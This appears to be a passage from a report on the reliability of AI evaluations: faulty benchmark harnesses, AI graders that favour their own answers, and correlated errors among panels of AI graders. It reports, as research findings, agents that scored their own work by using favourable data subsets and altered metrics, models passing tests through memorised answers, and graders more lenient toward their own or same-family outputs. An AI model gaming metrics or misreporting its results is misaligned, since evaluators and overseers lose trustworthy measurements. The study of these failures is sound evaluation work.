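|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some requests are impossible, and the harness passes any agent that changes nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The checks vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or its layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the test's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
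| CVE-Bench, cybersecurity | The harness treats a command's appearance in a log as proof that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

The do-nothing agent in τ-bench outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which was a leading model when the test came out. The OSWorld fault shows that a harness can go wrong even when nobody changes its code. Models also sometimes find unintended ways to pass, and NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the test may then not measure what its builders think it does.

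SWE-bench Verified had faults even after unusually careful human review. Each task comes from a real bug report and the fix that a project's maintainers accepted. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. After the model edits the code, the harness runs some tests that should pass only if the bug is gone and others that check that everything else still works, and the model must pass them all. But these tests came with the maintainers' fix, and nobody designed them to grade a different one.

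OpenAI knew that this caused problems. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any problem they found. Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults.

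In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow. For example, one test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the bug report, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. In another 26, the tests were too wide. In one case, the project's maintainers had fixed three bugs at once, and the model had to pass the tests for all three although it was given the report for only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

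The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the whole test, so if no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so that limit would have left little room for improvement.

Some models passed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggests that they may have relied on information remembered from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these tasks. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that others do the same.

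The tests also accept some wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix, and report that this made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. Three human experts per task did not prevent either kind of error, so an AI-written harness with some bugs isn't necessarily worse than what evaluators had before.

### When agents score their own work

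*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the more direct evidence on agents that handle evaluation code. The researchers gave AI agents the papers, code and data from five published scientific benchmarks and asked them to improve the results on 12 tasks. The agents also scored their own work, and in five of the 12 tasks the final score was unreliable. For example, some agents reported results on only a favourable part of the test data, and some changed how the metric worked.

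Zhong and colleagues don't attribute this to bad intent. The original researchers' released code often lacked a clear definition of the metric, a fixed split between training and test data, or complete evaluation scripts. An agent then has to fill the gaps while trying to raise the score. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether researchers under the same pressure would have done better.

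For the main study, the researchers rebuilt each benchmark with help from Claude Opus 4.6. They accepted a rebuilt version only if it reproduced the published result within a set tolerance and two human reviewers agreed it matched the paper. Three benchmarks needed a training pipeline the original release had left out. The agents could no longer see the test data, and a separate agent did the scoring. A third agent inspected the finished runs and found no misconduct. Because the researchers repaired the code and separated the roles at the same time, it isn't clear how much each change helped.

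Claude Opus 4.6 was also one of the four agents tested, and it achieved the largest average improvement, 10.4%. It was the default scorer too. To check for favouritism, Zhong and colleagues had three other agents repeat the scoring and inspection for half of each agent's runs. The results agreed, so it is unlikely that the scorer was biased. Claude could still have benefited from having helped to rebuild the benchmarks, although the rebuilt versions had to match published results, which would have limited how far they could drift in its favour.

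### Faults that AI agents helped to find

AI agents have also exposed errors that people had missed, sometimes just by taking the test. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents passed one type of task so consistently that Zhu and colleagues became suspicious. The agents had not reported a bug, but the researchers investigated and found that a network setting let agents pass without doing what the task required. After the researchers corrected it, success rates fell by 10%.

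In its SWE-bench Verified audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether models had seen the benchmark's answers during training. For every task, GPT-5 prompted three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns and adapted its approach to their replies. An AI grader judged how much each model remembered, and in the strongest cases a second grader checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. The process took 1,500 conversations, which an evaluator probably wouldn't pay people to conduct.

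Agents are also useful for ordinary debugging. When users of Codex ran into strange behaviour, OpenAI engineers used Codex to find errors in how the software assembled the text that it sent to the model. That harness was part of a commercial product, but an evaluation harness can have the same kind of bug. If the hospital's harness cut the medication list off long letters, a coding agent might well find the cause quickly, but only once someone suspected a problem.

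### Why code review may not catch the errors

The usual safeguard is for a person to read each change before it goes into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked developers to double their output with AI. By the end, the company was handling 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

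| Share of code changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period. Most of the additional work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. This is less reassuring for evaluation code than for ordinary software, because users notice when a product breaks, while a faulty harness usually produces a plausible number. An engineer who expects a score of 80% and gets 60% will look for a bug, but one who gets 82% probably won't. An agent told to fix the evaluation may also stop once the score looks as expected. In a test of dangerous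 capabilities the bias may be reversed, because the developer hopes for a low score.

The company in this study isn't in the business of evaluating AI models, and teams that are may review their harnesses more carefully. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), some of them from the University of Oxford and SaferAI, considered what could go wrong inside an imaginary AI developer, with safeguards based on what real developers have published. They used methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for finding accidents in which no single part fails.

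Their analysis questions whether human reviewers can keep up with the volume of code changes. It also points out that code review examines changes one at a time and can miss their combined effect. In a harness, for example, an agent might propose a longer time limit one week, an extra retry the next, and later more lenient answer parsing. A reviewer could sensibly approve each change, but together they could raise the score by several points without any improvement in the model.

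Another difficulty is that the agent usually explains its own change. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that reviewers read this explanation along with the code and tend to accept the agent's account of what it was trying to do. Over months, reviewers and the agent also come to judge new work against the agent's earlier code and tests, so the tests are likely to miss anything the agent consistently overlooks.

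Suppose a coding agent builds the hospital's harness and cuts every letter off after two pages. It also writes tests, but the sample letters are all one page long, so the tests pass. The agent truthfully describes the function as one that "loads and formats the letters", and a busy reviewer approves the code.

This hazard analysis identifies ways review could fail but does not measure how often it does. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and acknowledge that other analysts could draw different conclusions from the same material. No study described here has measured how many harness errors reviewers miss when an AI agent wrote the code. An evaluator could measure this by planting known faults.

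The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a chapter on writing evaluation code. It recommends version numbers, separate modules and clear documentation, but doesn't mention code written by AI. Its advice on record-keeping is still useful for such code. The Network tells evaluators to store the exact version of the code with every set of results and, when they find a fault, to consider whether to repeat the affected runs. If the evaluator doesn't freeze the code before the final run, an agent may repair the harness partway through, and without those records nobody could tell which version produced which scores.

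## AI graders and favouritism toward their own outputs

A harness can collect every answer correctly and still report the wrong score if the grader misjudges the answers. Research on AI graders usually starts from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues published in 2023. According to *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), this early work found that AI graders agreed well with people, but were swayed by the order of the answers, preferred longer ones, and favoured their own. Researchers still find all three effects in newer models, but they disagree about how much of graders' apparent preference for their own answers is really favouritism.

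### Three ways to grade an answer

In a comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The hospital's grader would read a letter and both models' summaries of it. This works for qualities that are hard to define, such as readability, because the grader doesn't have to set a minimum standard. Without that standard, a comparison can't show whether either summary is safe to use.

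A grader using a rubric receives one answer and a list of criteria, such as "says that the doctor stopped the blood thinner", and judges the answer on each one. Some evaluators ask for an overall mark instead. The grader needs enough medical knowledge to apply the criteria, and a strict grader's marks aren't comparable with a lenient one's.

When there is a reference answer, the grader only has to decide whether the model's answer matches it. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei et al., 2026) used this method to test 38 models on 235 questions that people find easy, such as a request to repeat a number exactly 31 times. Each reference gives the expected answer, the conditions for accepting it and some common mistakes. The grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, can run code to check things like counts. It is instructed to reject a response that doesn't clearly state a final answer, even if the working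 would have led to the right one.

### How grading errors change a score

Suppose that a model truly succeeds on a share *p* of the questions. The grader accepts a share *s* of its correct answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. Correct answers then contribute *p* · *s* to the score and wrong answers contribute (1 − *p*) · *f*, so

observed score = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

The earlier example of a grader that reverses one verdict in ten is the case where *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1 for both models. The ranking is at risk when *s* or *f* differs between models:

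| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (*p*) | 70% | 72% |
| Share of correct answers accepted (*s*) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of wrong answers accepted (*f*) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Points from correct answers | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| Points from wrong answers | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Observed score | 72.5% | 70.6% |

Model B is two points better than Model A but appears two points worse. Model A would appear better if the grader accepted more than about 14% of A's wrong answers.

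An ordinary accuracy check might not reveal the problem. This grader correctly judges 90.5% of Model A's answers and 94.2% of Model B's, and many evaluators would accept either figure.

The damage also depends on how often the models fail. If both models truly succeeded 95% of the time, there would be few wrong answers to accept, and the same difference in *f* would give Model A an advantage of only 0.6 points. At a 50% success rate, the advantage would be six points. Lenient grading therefore matters most on hard tests, which evaluators need to compare the strongest models.

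### Self-preference and deserved preference

In terms of the formula, a grader shows self-preference if *s* or *f* is higher for its own answers than for other models' answers to equally hard questions. A grader that is equally lenient to all models has a high *f* but no self-preference. A grader that picks its own answers because they are better doesn't show self-preference either.

A grader may pick its own answer because it is biased or because that answer is better, so counting how often this happens does not measure bias alone. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate self-preference, where the grader's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it isn't.

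Awuni and colleagues show that the simple count can be misleading. They had models from four open-weight families compare answers from all four, with no model grading its own answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, while the Yi grader showed no such gap. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's were the weakest, so these figures don't separate favouritism from answer quality.

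To remove this difference in quality, the researchers compared how different graders scored the same answers. Qwen's answers earned 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen grader and 54.4% from the other graders. Yi's answers earned 49.7% from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the others. Both graders favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

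### Eight current models grade their own medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, applied the same idea to newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while caring for patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, in random order and without names. A grader's bias is the average rank that the other seven graders gave its answer, minus the rank it gave that answer itself. The ranks below follow from the biases and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report:

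| Grader | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank the others gave them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.74 | 4.68 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.44 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.84 | 4.08 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.04 | 2.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.89 | 6.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.02 | 4.70 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.81 | 4.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.68 | 7.00 | 0.32 |

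Graders' average bias toward their own answers was 1.22 places in the ranking. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but this was mostly deserved, since the other graders also ranked them best. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other graders ranked them in the middle. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other graders did.

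Physicians hadn't finished their blind review of the answers, so there is no expert ranking to compare with the graders' rankings. But the ranks that the graders gave their own answers can't all be correct, because the true ranks of eight answers must add up to 36 and these add up to only about 27.5. On average, the graders ranked their own answers just over one place too high, whatever the correct order is. Random mistakes wouldn't produce this result, because a grader that ranked answers at random would place its own in the middle on average.

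The bias was about the same (1.26) when Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric and just asked for a ranking. It was roughly half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other graders did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. An evaluator who looked only at the marks might have concluded that Terra was biased against its own answers.

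### How much of it is uncertainty?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng drew attention to self-preference with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had models judge news summaries and found that graders better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. This raised the worry that models treat their own work differently because they recognise it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated this study and three others with a stricter control. Suppose a grader got a hard question wrong and now has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it guesses, it will pick its own answer half the time. This looks like harmful self-preference, but the grader would have been just as likely to pick another model's wrong answer.

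The researchers therefore replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how much less often the grader picked it. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. In half of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was not statistically significant.

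The results varied between models. On a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39%, but only 7 of those 39 percentage points remained after the correction. For Gemma 2 9B, 23 of 44 points remained. These models are older and mostly small, so they are probably unsure more often than current ones.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied questions where a program can determine the right verdict. For each grader, they divided the share of its own failures that it wrongly accepted by the share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly accepted. This is the ratio of two values of *f* in the formula, and a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If Model A were the grader in the example above, its ratio would be 0.20/0.08, or 2.5.

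On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the graders judged whether code would pass each of a set of tests. GPT-5's ratio was about 20. To check whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues split the problems into four groups by difficulty. The ratio was zero in the easiest group and between 7 and 15 in the other three, so difficulty explains only part of the effect. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so even a ratio of 20 involved few errors and might barely change a score.

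The other results showed less bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 on the same test. On IFEval, which checks whether models follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a confidence interval wide enough to be consistent with no bias.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than its general leniency would predict. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 points more. But Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to overlook its own failures than those of unrelated models. The reference verdicts in this test came from a vote among five AI graders, not from doctors.

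None of these designs fully separates favouritism from blind spots. A grader that overlooks the same drug interactions it left out of its own summary would accept more of its own failures even if it had no preference for its own work, and the score would be just as wrong.

### Familiar wording

A grader may also favour its own answers because their wording is predictable to it. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, since it tends to pick words to which it assigns a high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that graders gave low-perplexity answers too much credit, whether or not the graders had written them.

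Awuni and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On average, their graders assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability in same-family answers as in other families' answers. When the researchers accounted for this difference in their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. Predictability may not be the main cause everywhere, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to graders' ability to recognise their own work.

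Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether models favour their own choices when none of the wording is theirs. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections without being told which model had made each one. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the researchers found no overall self-preference once they accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks. Rating a list of story elements is quite different from grading a medical summary, but the result suggests that wording is an important part of the effect.

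### Telling the grader who wrote the answer

Chae and colleagues then labelled the selections, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten graders gave higher ratings to selections labelled as their own. The average rating was 4.9 on a seven-point scale with this label and 4.5 with the other, and the true source of the selection made almost no difference.

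Labels had a much smaller effect in Ansari and colleagues' medical test. Naming the model that wrote each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names would do little to prevent self-preference. A grader may rely more on a label when it has little else to judge by, as with a list of story elements.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for this bias, which Anthropic ran because it often asks Claude to review transcripts, including those of other Claude models. A weaker Claude model produced transcripts of an agent at work, and in some of them the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user. Anthropic told each grader that the transcript came from either Claude or another leading model, then compared the ratings for safe behaviour on a ten-point scale.

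Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed Claude had produced the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was noticeably more lenient in three of four versions of the test. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a "Claude" label has little effect on the stronger models' grading. But an average of 0.2 points could come from a tiny shift on every transcript or a two-point shift on one in ten, and the second would matter much more. Anthropic also deliberately used transcripts that the graders had not written, so the test can't show whether a grader favours its own work when it isn't told whose it is. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 favoured its own work by almost one place out of eight without being told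 whose it was.

### Grading in the same conversation

Many coding agents write code and then check whether it is correct in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models are worse at grading code this way than when they see the same code in a new conversation.

The researchers had models fix bugs from SWE-bench, the collection of tasks from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn, and then rate their own fixes. The project's tests showed which fixes worked. The researchers measured the quality of the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

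When GPT-5 rated its own fixes in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken fixes, so *f* would rise more than *s*. In another test, one version of the set-up made a grader five times more likely to approve insecure code the models had written.

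Simply telling the grader that it had written the code usually changed its score by less than half a point out of ten. Letting it reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the favouritism. An easy remedy is to start a new conversation and paste in the work.

Evaluators could miss this problem if they validate the grader on a fixed set of examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation made the fixes look like its own. Its ratings became less accurate only when it had written the code itself. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller for an agent that has worked on something for hours.

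### Graders that helped to train the model under test

A grader can also favour models trained on data that the grader itself generated. Dawei Li, Renliang Sun and colleagues called this "preference leakage" in a 2025 paper (as summarised by Pombal and colleagues).

Suppose a developer trained Model B on thousands of examples written by Model A. Model B would pick up some of Model A's phrasing and standards for a good summary. If Model A then graded Models B and C, it might favour B, even though different companies built A and B.

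### A Gemini grader that was stricter with Google's models

Santelmo and colleagues checked whether their Gemini grader favoured Google's models and found signs of the opposite. People had labelled 154 responses by hand:

| Answers | Wrong answers that the grader accepted | Correct answers that the grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Text, Google models | 0 of 8 | 1 of 13 |
| Text, other models | 2 of 33 | 0 of 34 |
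| Images, Google models | 1 of 15 | 2 of 18 |
| Images, other models | 3 of 20 | 0 of 13 |

The grader accepted a smaller share of wrong answers from Google's models and rejected more of their correct ones. But these differences are based on only nine mistakes in total, and two or three different verdicts would have changed the pattern. The results support nothing stronger than the researchers' own conclusion that there is no substantial evidence of a bias toward Google. An evaluator would need about 130 wrong answers from each model to reliably detect a difference as large as the one in the earlier example (0.20 against 0.08).

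Still, a grader would be expected to show less favouritism here than in the medical rankings, because Santelmo and colleagues gave it the correct answer, a list of common mistakes and a way to run code, which left little room for its own preferences. Pombal and colleagues likewise found more self-preference when graders compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave a mark. They suggest that a grader may recognise its own answer more easily when it sees two side by side.

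### Order and length

The order of the answers can affect a grader's choice more than which model wrote them. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers in each comparison, their graders picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases, and the Gemma grader did so in 78.8%. Random choices would differ only half the time, so these graders were often choosing by position. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a disagreement as a tie. This stops the order from favouring one model, but with graders like these it turns more than half of the comparisons into ties. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

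Graders also tend to prefer longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a 1.31-place improvement in rank, after controlling for which model wrote it. In the simulated consultations, the improvement was between 1.7 and 3 places.

Longer answers may deserve some of their higher scores, because they can be more complete. But Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. If Model A writes longer summaries than Model B, the hospital's grader could score them higher for that reason alone, even though a busy doctor might want the shorter ones.

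### Where graders agree with people

AI graders do best when they have something definite to check. Santelmo and colleagues' grader agreed with people on 96.6% of text answers and 90.9% of images. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of answers that the grader had accepted and rejected. This makes the figures more informative, because if 90% of the answers in a sample are correct, a grader that accepts everything will agree with people 90% of the time.

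A model's ability also matters. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 97% accurate, while the smallest Gemma model was 46% accurate, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Agreement is much lower on which of two chatbot answers is better. Two researchers in Awuni and colleagues' study labelled 400 comparisons and agreed on only 66.5% of them. Even on those, the AI graders matched the researchers just 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict. The low agreement is therefore partly due to the task, since people who disagree with each other can't give a grader a clear standard to meet.

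AI graders also have trouble in languages other than English. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people label errors in 12,500 AI-written code comments in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. AI graders agreed with the human labels more than any other automatic method did. But they were inconsistent across languages and often too critical, and they did not reliably catch mistakes in language and meaning. If the hospital also wants summaries in Polish, a grader that did well on English letters would need a separate check by people who read Polish.

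## Shared mistakes among AI checkers

Evaluators often respond to an unreliable AI grader by adding more graders. If the hospital doesn't trust a single grader, it can have five models vote on each summary, so that when one is wrong, the others outvote it. This works well only if the graders make mistakes on different summaries.

### Two kinds of independence

Suppose two unconnected companies each supply a grader. In one letter, a patient's blood-pressure pill is replaced with a combined pill that contains the same drug and a second one. Model A's summary of the letter tells the patient to start the new pill but not to stop the old one, so the patient could take a double dose. Both graders learned from similar public texts, which seldom discuss this combination, and both pass the summary even though neither is biased toward Model A.

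Two AI graders are organisationally independent if different companies built them and neither company has a stake in the result. Their errors are statistically independent only if one grader's mistake on a summary doesn't change the chance that the other grader also gets it wrong. An evaluator has to compare the graders' mistakes to establish this, because a contract can guarantee only organisational independence.

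Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

both accept = *f*₁*f*₂ + ρ√(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) · *f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

If one AI grader accepts 10% of bad summaries and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same bad summary 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent. When their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 2.5%. It can reach 5%, in which case the weaker grader catches none of the stronger one's mistakes.

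### How many graders a panel is worth

For a larger panel, a formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of graders, meaning the number of independent graders that would be equally informative:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Averaging the scores of *n* graders divides the variance of their random error by *n* if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by the effective number of graders, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. Averaging five graders with ρ = 0.6 therefore reduces the variance only as much as averaging 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent graders.

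| Graders | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders.

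The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. All nine agreed on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

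Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the panel was worth only 2.7 graders. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on three tests of this kind and found that together they were worth between 2.0 and 2.2 graders.

Panels with the same effective number can differ in how often all their graders are wrong at once. Suppose each of three graders misjudges 10 of 100 letters, and each pair has two of those mistakes in common, which gives an effective number of about 2.5. If all three share the same two mistakes, the whole panel is wrong on two letters. If each pair shares a different two, the whole panel is never wrong at once, but the majority is wrong on six letters.

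Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all fail on the same question. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Some of the 17 problems may have wrong answer keys.

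Question format also mattered. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of the 52 models that had answered the full set chose the correct option. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were ten that no model answered correctly. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can hide a shared gap in knowledge. Discharge summaries are open-ended, like the questions without options.

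### How similar different models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement says little about shared blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

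Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they agree 90% of the time instead, CAPA is about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means agreement at the chance level and 1 means the models always agree. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

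In one study, nine models graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which showed how accurate they were and how much they resembled each grader. All nine graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and score averaged 0.84.

That figure overstates the bias, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a capable grader. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all remained statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%). The experiment doesn't prove that similarity caused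 the higher scores. Proving this would require making a model less similar to the grader without making it less capable.

Shared errors can produce this pattern without any favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' own answers as the answer key for other models. A grader that gets a question wrong marks the same wrong answer as correct and the right answer as wrong. Graders therefore overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. An older grader could understate a new model's abilities, which is dangerous if the test is meant to rule out harmful capabilities.

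Kim and colleagues also found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. After accounting for accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only two percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and seven on the second.

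In both studies, more accurate models made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If it continues, the strongest available graders will also be the most likely to make the same mistakes as a strong model.

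Measurements from 2026 still show heavy overlap in models' mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model gave the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

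Some shared errors come from habits that are usually correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer, and judged four to be real shared errors. In one, all the models followed the usual convention of giving an enthalpy (a measure of heat) per mole, which was wrong for that question. The voting method worked well overall, but it couldn't flag these cases because the models all agreed.

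### Mixing model families

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families graded better than one large model, at less than a seventh of the cost. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three different models, whose instructions and rating scales could also differ, reduced average bias by 37.0% in rating sentiment and 34.6% in rating toxicity. Groups of three models with identical instructions and scales reduced bias less.

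Adding votes from the same model helps much less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a very small Qwen model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family lowered the panel's worth from 2.2 graders to 1.9.

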